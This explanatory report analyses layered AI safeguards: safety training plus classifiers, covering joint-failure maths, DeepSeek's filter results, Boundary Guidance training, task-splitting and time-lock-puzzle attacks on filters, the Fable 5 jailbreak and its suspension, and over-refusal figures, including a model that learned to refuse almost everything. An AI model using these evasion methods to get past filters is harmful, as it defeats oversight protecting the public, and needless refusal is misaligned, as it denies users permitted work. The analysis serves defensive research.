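Professionals who want fewer blocks therefore have to complete paperwork, give up some privacy and wait for approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though Red Team decisions currently take longer. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon, under an earlier version of the programme. Two days is too long for a company that first applies during a break-in, so security teams need to apply before an emergency. Approved users may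 still face refusals and blocks on permitted work.

Access for biologists has developed more slowly. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, set up with the US government, offers professionals its Mythos models with looser biology safeguards. As of August, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants, and other biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to its Opus models. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers", and it offers looser ones to selected institutions after considering their biosafety and security controls. For another programme, OpenAI asks organisations to explain who they are and what they want to do.

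## Attacks on the combined system and what each layer stops

An attacker has to get past both the model's safety training and its filter. If the model fails on 10% of attacks, the filter misses 5%, and the failures are independent, only 0.5% of attacks succeed. If every attack that the filter misses also works on the model, 5% succeed. The filter cuts successful attacks by a factor of 20 in the first case but only by half in the second, even though each layer's failure rate is the same in both cases.

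### Why both layers fail on the same attack

The share of attacks that succeed is:

P(model fails) × P(filter misses the attack, given that the model fails)

A test of the filter alone measures how often it misses attacks in general. The formula requires the filter's miss rate on attacks that work on the model, which may be much higher because some attacks are hard for any system to recognise.

Suppose that one attack in ten is in a language for which the developer has few examples. The model fails on 55% of these attacks and the filter misses 32%. On all other attacks, the model fails on 5% and the filter misses 2%. The overall rates are still 10% and 5%. Even if the failures are unrelated within each group, successful attacks in that language make up 1.76% of all attacks, and successful attacks in other languages make up another 0.09%. The total, 1.85%, is nearly four times the 0.5% a developer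 would get by multiplying the overall rates.

If a developer trains the model and the filter on the same conversations, both will have the same gaps. Building both from the same base model (the model that pretraining produces) may have a similar effect, because both then start out interpreting an unusual phrase the same way. Using different data and a different base model should help, but two models trained on the same public collections of attacks could still miss the same attacks.

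Attackers can also make both layers fail on the same attempt by keeping what worked in earlier attempts and changing the rest. At a success rate of 0.5%, random attempts would take 200 tries on average. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt might get past the model in about 10 tries and the filter in about 20, or about 30 in total, if the two solutions work together. A developer can make this harder by giving the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request. But people with harmless questions then can't tell whether a filter stopped them, and Fable 5's critics had asked for more openness about that.

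### DeepSeek's filter on and off

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek reports how its R1 model behaved with and without the company's risk control system. After each exchange, the system checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the exchange and 11 safety standards to another model, DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether the exchange should be retracted. R1 and V3 share a base model, and R1 also trained on some of V3's fine-tuning data, so we might expect them to make the same mistakes.

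DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions in total. To test jailbreaks, they combined these questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and agreed with human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample.

| System | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, plain questions | Refused, jailbreaks |
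|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 25.4% | 46.5% |

The filter cut R1's unsafe responses to jailbreaks by 95%, almost the same proportion as in Anthropic's automated test, where successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4%. It cut unsafe responses to plain questions by only 66%. Many of those questions concerned stereotypes or family ethics, and V3 may have classified some borderline answers differently from GPT-4o.

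The results for V3 are more surprising because V3 was reviewing its own answers. Turning the filter on reduced the share of jailbreaks that produced unsafe responses from 36.4% to 2.3%. A jailbroken model can apparently still detect harm in its own answer when it checks that answer under a separate prompt. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found a similar gap in a Mistral model. Using the same model to answer and to filter therefore doesn't make both layers fail on all the same attacks.

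However, the test used fixed attack templates, and DeepSeek doesn't report that anyone revised them after seeing what the filter blocked. The keyword list is also a weak point, because V3 never reviews a harmful question that contains none of the listed words.

The filter also removed some safe answers. R1's refusal rate on plain questions rose by 21.7 percentage points. About 16.7 points of that rise came from refusals that replaced unsafe answers, and the other 5 came from refusals that replaced safe ones. All the questions were about sensitive subjects, so the figures don't measure how often the filter would interrupt ordinary users.

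DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages and gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. Without the filter, R1 scored 74.2% of the available points; with it, R1 scored 85.9%. A system that refused every question would have scored 80%, which is higher than R1's score without the filter.

The best current models resist jailbreaks far better than R1, which came out in January 2025. But R1's weights are still available, and anyone who runs them without a filter gets the results in the first row of the table. DeepSeek recommends that developers who build services on R1 add a similar filter and set their own safety standards for it. A company could copy much of DeepSeek's filter, because V3's weights are public and the supplement includes the review prompt.

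### Training a model to suit its filter

Developers usually train the model and the filter separately, or train the model to avoid responses that the filter would block. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that the second approach teaches the model to write responses that score just below the threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes. Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards the model for staying away from the threshold:

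*R* = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|

Here *u* is a reward model's score for helpfulness, *t* is the filter's estimate of the probability that the response is unsafe, and 0.5 is the threshold. The second term is only 0.05 for a response with a *t* of 0.45, but 0.45 for one with a *t* of 0.05. It is also 0.45 for a response with a *t* of 0.95, because the filter will almost certainly block it.

Rewarding a response for being obviously unsafe makes sense because the system does worst on responses that score at the threshold, provided that higher scores mean a higher chance of harm. If the developer has chosen the threshold well, showing and blocking a response are equally good options at that score. Showing it is better at lower scores, and blocking it is better at higher scores.

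Ball and Haupt tested this on four small open-weight models, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. The training set had 4,000 jailbreak prompts, 3,000 ordinary requests and 880 harmful questions. GPT-4.1 scored what users would see, counting a blocked response as completely harmless but unhelpful. Average harmfulness fell for all four models. It dropped from 0.19 to 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and from 0.14 to 0.03 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Helpfulness rose slightly for two models, and the changes for the other two were too small to distinguish from chance.

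The main comparison was with the same models before Boundary Guidance training, so it shows that the method helped, but not that it works better than training a model to avoid its filter.

The researchers also tried rewarding clearly unsafe responses to harmful prompts and clearly safe responses to harmless ones. The models refused less often and wrote more explicit answers, and the filter didn't catch them all. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models, and helpfulness fell for all of them. A developer who relies on the filter to block harmful answers can therefore end up with a more harmful model.

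The quality of the filter also mattered. Training with ShieldGemma, a 2-billion-parameter filter, without a separate reward for helpfulness reduced harmfulness from 0.46 to 0.11 but also reduced helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. The smallest model learned to refuse almost everything when it was trained on the filter's score alone.

Boundary Guidance could make joint failures more common. If the filter scores a certain kind of harmful text as clearly safe, training gives the model a high reward for writing it. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk, and they haven't tested what happens when a developer trains a model with one filter and deploys it with another. Switching the filter off could be worse still, because training rewarded some responses that only the filter would have stopped.

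### Splitting a harmful task into harmless parts

Some attacks get past a filter even if it judges every exchange correctly. For example, someone planning to rob a museum could ask about its opening hours in one conversation, van hire in another and guards' shift patterns in a third. Each answer is harmless by itself, and only the robber knows the purpose of the questions.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe the general problem. Let *w* be something the developer wants to forbid, *e*₁ to *e*ₙ its parts, and *S* the way they fit together:

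*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

If each part of *S* is permissible, a filter that checks one conversation at a time will allow them all. No single conversation contains *S*, so making the filter more accurate doesn't help. The developer could forbid the parts too, but would then have to refuse many people who want them for ordinary reasons.

The attacker has to know *S*, or at least enough of it to ask for the right parts. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that will output any letter of the alphabet. An attacker could in principle use it to spell out any forbidden text, but only if they already knew what the text said. Splitting a task is therefore most useful to people with some expertise. A beginner who wants to make a chemical weapon may not know what to ask for, though the model might also supply part of the plan.

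Safety training has the same weakness, because a model given only one conversation has no more information about the user's purpose than the filter does. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, by controlling who can use a model and monitoring each user's activity. Anthropic's monitoring for businesses does some of this, but a system that reviews a whole account can still miss a task that someone splits across several accounts.

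Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, considers this threat unlikely because the company designed its classifiers to block attempts to get dangerous help through harmless-looking questions. This may work when the questions contain some trace of their purpose, but it doesn't address questions identical to those a student would ask.

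Glukhov and colleagues also prove two broader results. The first uses Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can always determine from a program's code whether the program will behave in a forbidden way. A perfect malware filter is therefore impossible in theory. The paper acknowledges that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. An imperfect filter can also still be useful, and it can block any program it can't assess.

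The second result is that if a user might know how to decode any answer into a forbidden one, a filter that tries to block every encoded version of a forbidden answer has to block everything. The proof assumes that the model can follow any encoding instructions exactly. It applies only to filters that read the answer alone, so it doesn't cover probes, or classifiers that also read the request. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee the reliability of such methods, but they don't prove that the methods must fail.

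### When the filter is weaker than the model

A filter usually has to be much smaller than the model it protects, or it would cost too much to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that this difference in size can leave a gap in protection that no amount of training will close.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a known amount of computing time to solve. One version asks for the remainder when a huge power of *r* is divided by *n*:

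*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

The number *n* is the product of two primes. If *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77, the puzzle is to find the remainder when 2 to the power of 1,024 is divided by 77. A solver can start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after each step, to get 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Dividing 1,024 by 6 × 10 leaves a remainder of 4, and 2 to the power of 4 is also 16. In a real puzzle, *n* is too large for anyone else to factorise and *t* may be in the billions. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't speed up the process.

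An attacker could lock a harmful request inside a puzzle that takes a lot of computing time to solve, then hide the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. A model with enough computing time could solve the puzzle and read the request, but a filter with much less time couldn't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model for which this attack works.

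The proof requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds, and it doesn't show that any existing chatbot does this. The paper accepts that this behaviour may be contrived, but warns against dismissing artificial examples. In 2016, an attacker exploited a seemingly theoretical weakness in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network to steal over $60 million.

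The proof also assumes that the time-lock puzzles are secure, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and can't see inside it. Probes and Anthropic's self-assessment use the protected model's processing, so they don't meet the last condition. The theorem therefore doesn't show that either method must fail, or that either would succeed.

A further proof covers output filters, including some that use more computing time than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is hard to detect. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Working instructions for a nerve agent are probably much closer to the easy case, at least for a classifier trained on chemistry.

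They conclude that developers can't make an untrustworthy model safe by surrounding it with filters, and that good judgment has to be part of the model. This is a reason to invest in safety training, but not to remove the filter. The theorems rule out a guarantee against every possible attack on every possible model, but a developer choosing safeguards wants to know how many real attacks each would stop. A filter that stops 95% of the attacks that get past training is valuable even if somebody could design a puzzle to defeat it.

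### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to the model because of a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. According to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon invests in Anthropic and hosts its models.

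The US government used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern. The order barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

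Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack the safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them had found a universal jailbreak, and Amazon's method wasn't one either, because it unlocked only one kind of behaviour.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same tasks. Many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work, which the filter had blocked as part of its safety margin.

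The failure was smaller than a count of errors suggests. Both layers made an error, since the filter missed a request it should have blocked and the model complied, but the model's training may have given it no reason to refuse, because programmers have to find a flaw before they can fix it. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. The government's caution was also understandable, since officials couldn't rule out in the first few days that the same method would unlock something worse.

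Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic already knew about this technique, so the 99% figure is weak evidence about how the classifier would handle a new one.

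On June 26, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department had first reviewed the national security concerns. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic promised in return to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about any malicious use it found, and to contribute to standards for later models.

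Fable 5 returned on July 1, after a suspension of almost three weeks. The suspension blocked every legitimate request, as a filter with a false positive rate of 100% would. Anthropic could block the technique without retraining Fable 5, but it couldn't restore access until the government was satisfied.

### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic argued that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, so developers didn't know which reports were most urgent and governments didn't know when to act. It began drafting a severity scale with four criteria, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

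| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works only on narrow targets | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
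| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known |

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a fuller draft for cybersecurity. The company adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.

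By this standard, the Amazon jailbreak would probably be CJS-0, because weaker models could do everything it unlocked. The rating would be very different if the same method had found flaws no other model could find. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its filters, which are meant to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. The filters' safety margin also catches many easier ones.

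The score for capability gain depends on when someone assesses the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had discovered it then, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been substantial. A model that finds it today adds nothing, because every security scanner already detects it.

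This makes sense for deciding how urgently to repair a filter, but as free tools improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower score, even if more criminals are using it. If several developers released models with equally weak safeguards, each could point to the others and argue that its own jailbreaks added little.

Anthropic can't lower the calculated level, but it can raise it if, for instance, a narrow jailbreak reveals one devastating flaw or the company has no quick fix. This rule limits a developer's ability to play down an embarrassing report, though the developer still chooses the four scores. Independent scoring would be more convincing, especially when a company's access to its market may depend on the result.

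Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. One example would be a jailbreak that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day.

### How quickly a developer can repair a filter

A year before the Amazon report, Anthropic measured how fast it could update its classifiers. The test, described in its 2025 safeguards report, used about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an early version of the Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic divided the prompts by date, had language models write variations on the earlier attacks, and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%.

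Dividing the prompts by date made the test more realistic than a random split, because the new classifier faced attacks that came after its training examples. But the same group wrote both halves and may have reused ideas. They had also chosen the later attacks to defeat the old classifier and had no chance to respond to the new one, so the true improvement against determined attackers is probably smaller than measured.

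Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. Releasing it could take days. On a set of advanced biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, although Anthropic thought more harmless biology examples would probably fix this. A developer in a hurry may have to accept extra false positives at first and remove them later.

Anthropic expected to fix many problems within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, but an attack that exposed a more basic weakness might require a new defence that takes weeks or months to develop. Its response to the Amazon report took more than two weeks, including the government's review, so training a classifier may be the quickest part of a repair.

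The developer also can't begin a repair until it learns about the jailbreak. If attackers use one in secret for 60 days, cutting the repair time from ten days to one reduces the total exposure only from 70 days to 61. The 2025 report describes several ways to find jailbreaks sooner. Classifiers that are too slow to run during a conversation can examine it afterwards, outside companies watch forums and black markets, and Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. Each method relies on different evidence, so a jailbreak that gets past the live filter may still be found by one of them. These slower measures limit how long a successful jailbreak remains useful, while safety training and live filters reduce how often attacks succeed.

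In 2025, Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. The company considered this tolerable because it thought a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make one of these weapons. In a 60-day project, such a jailbreak would be available on at most about 6 to 12 days, and the beginner might need to find a new one each time Anthropic blocked the last.

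Rapid repair can stop an attacker only if they still need the model when the repair is made. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might get a complete plan quickly and then carry it out without the model, so it claimed less protection against threats that need only a little help. A repair would come too late to stop the first person who did this.
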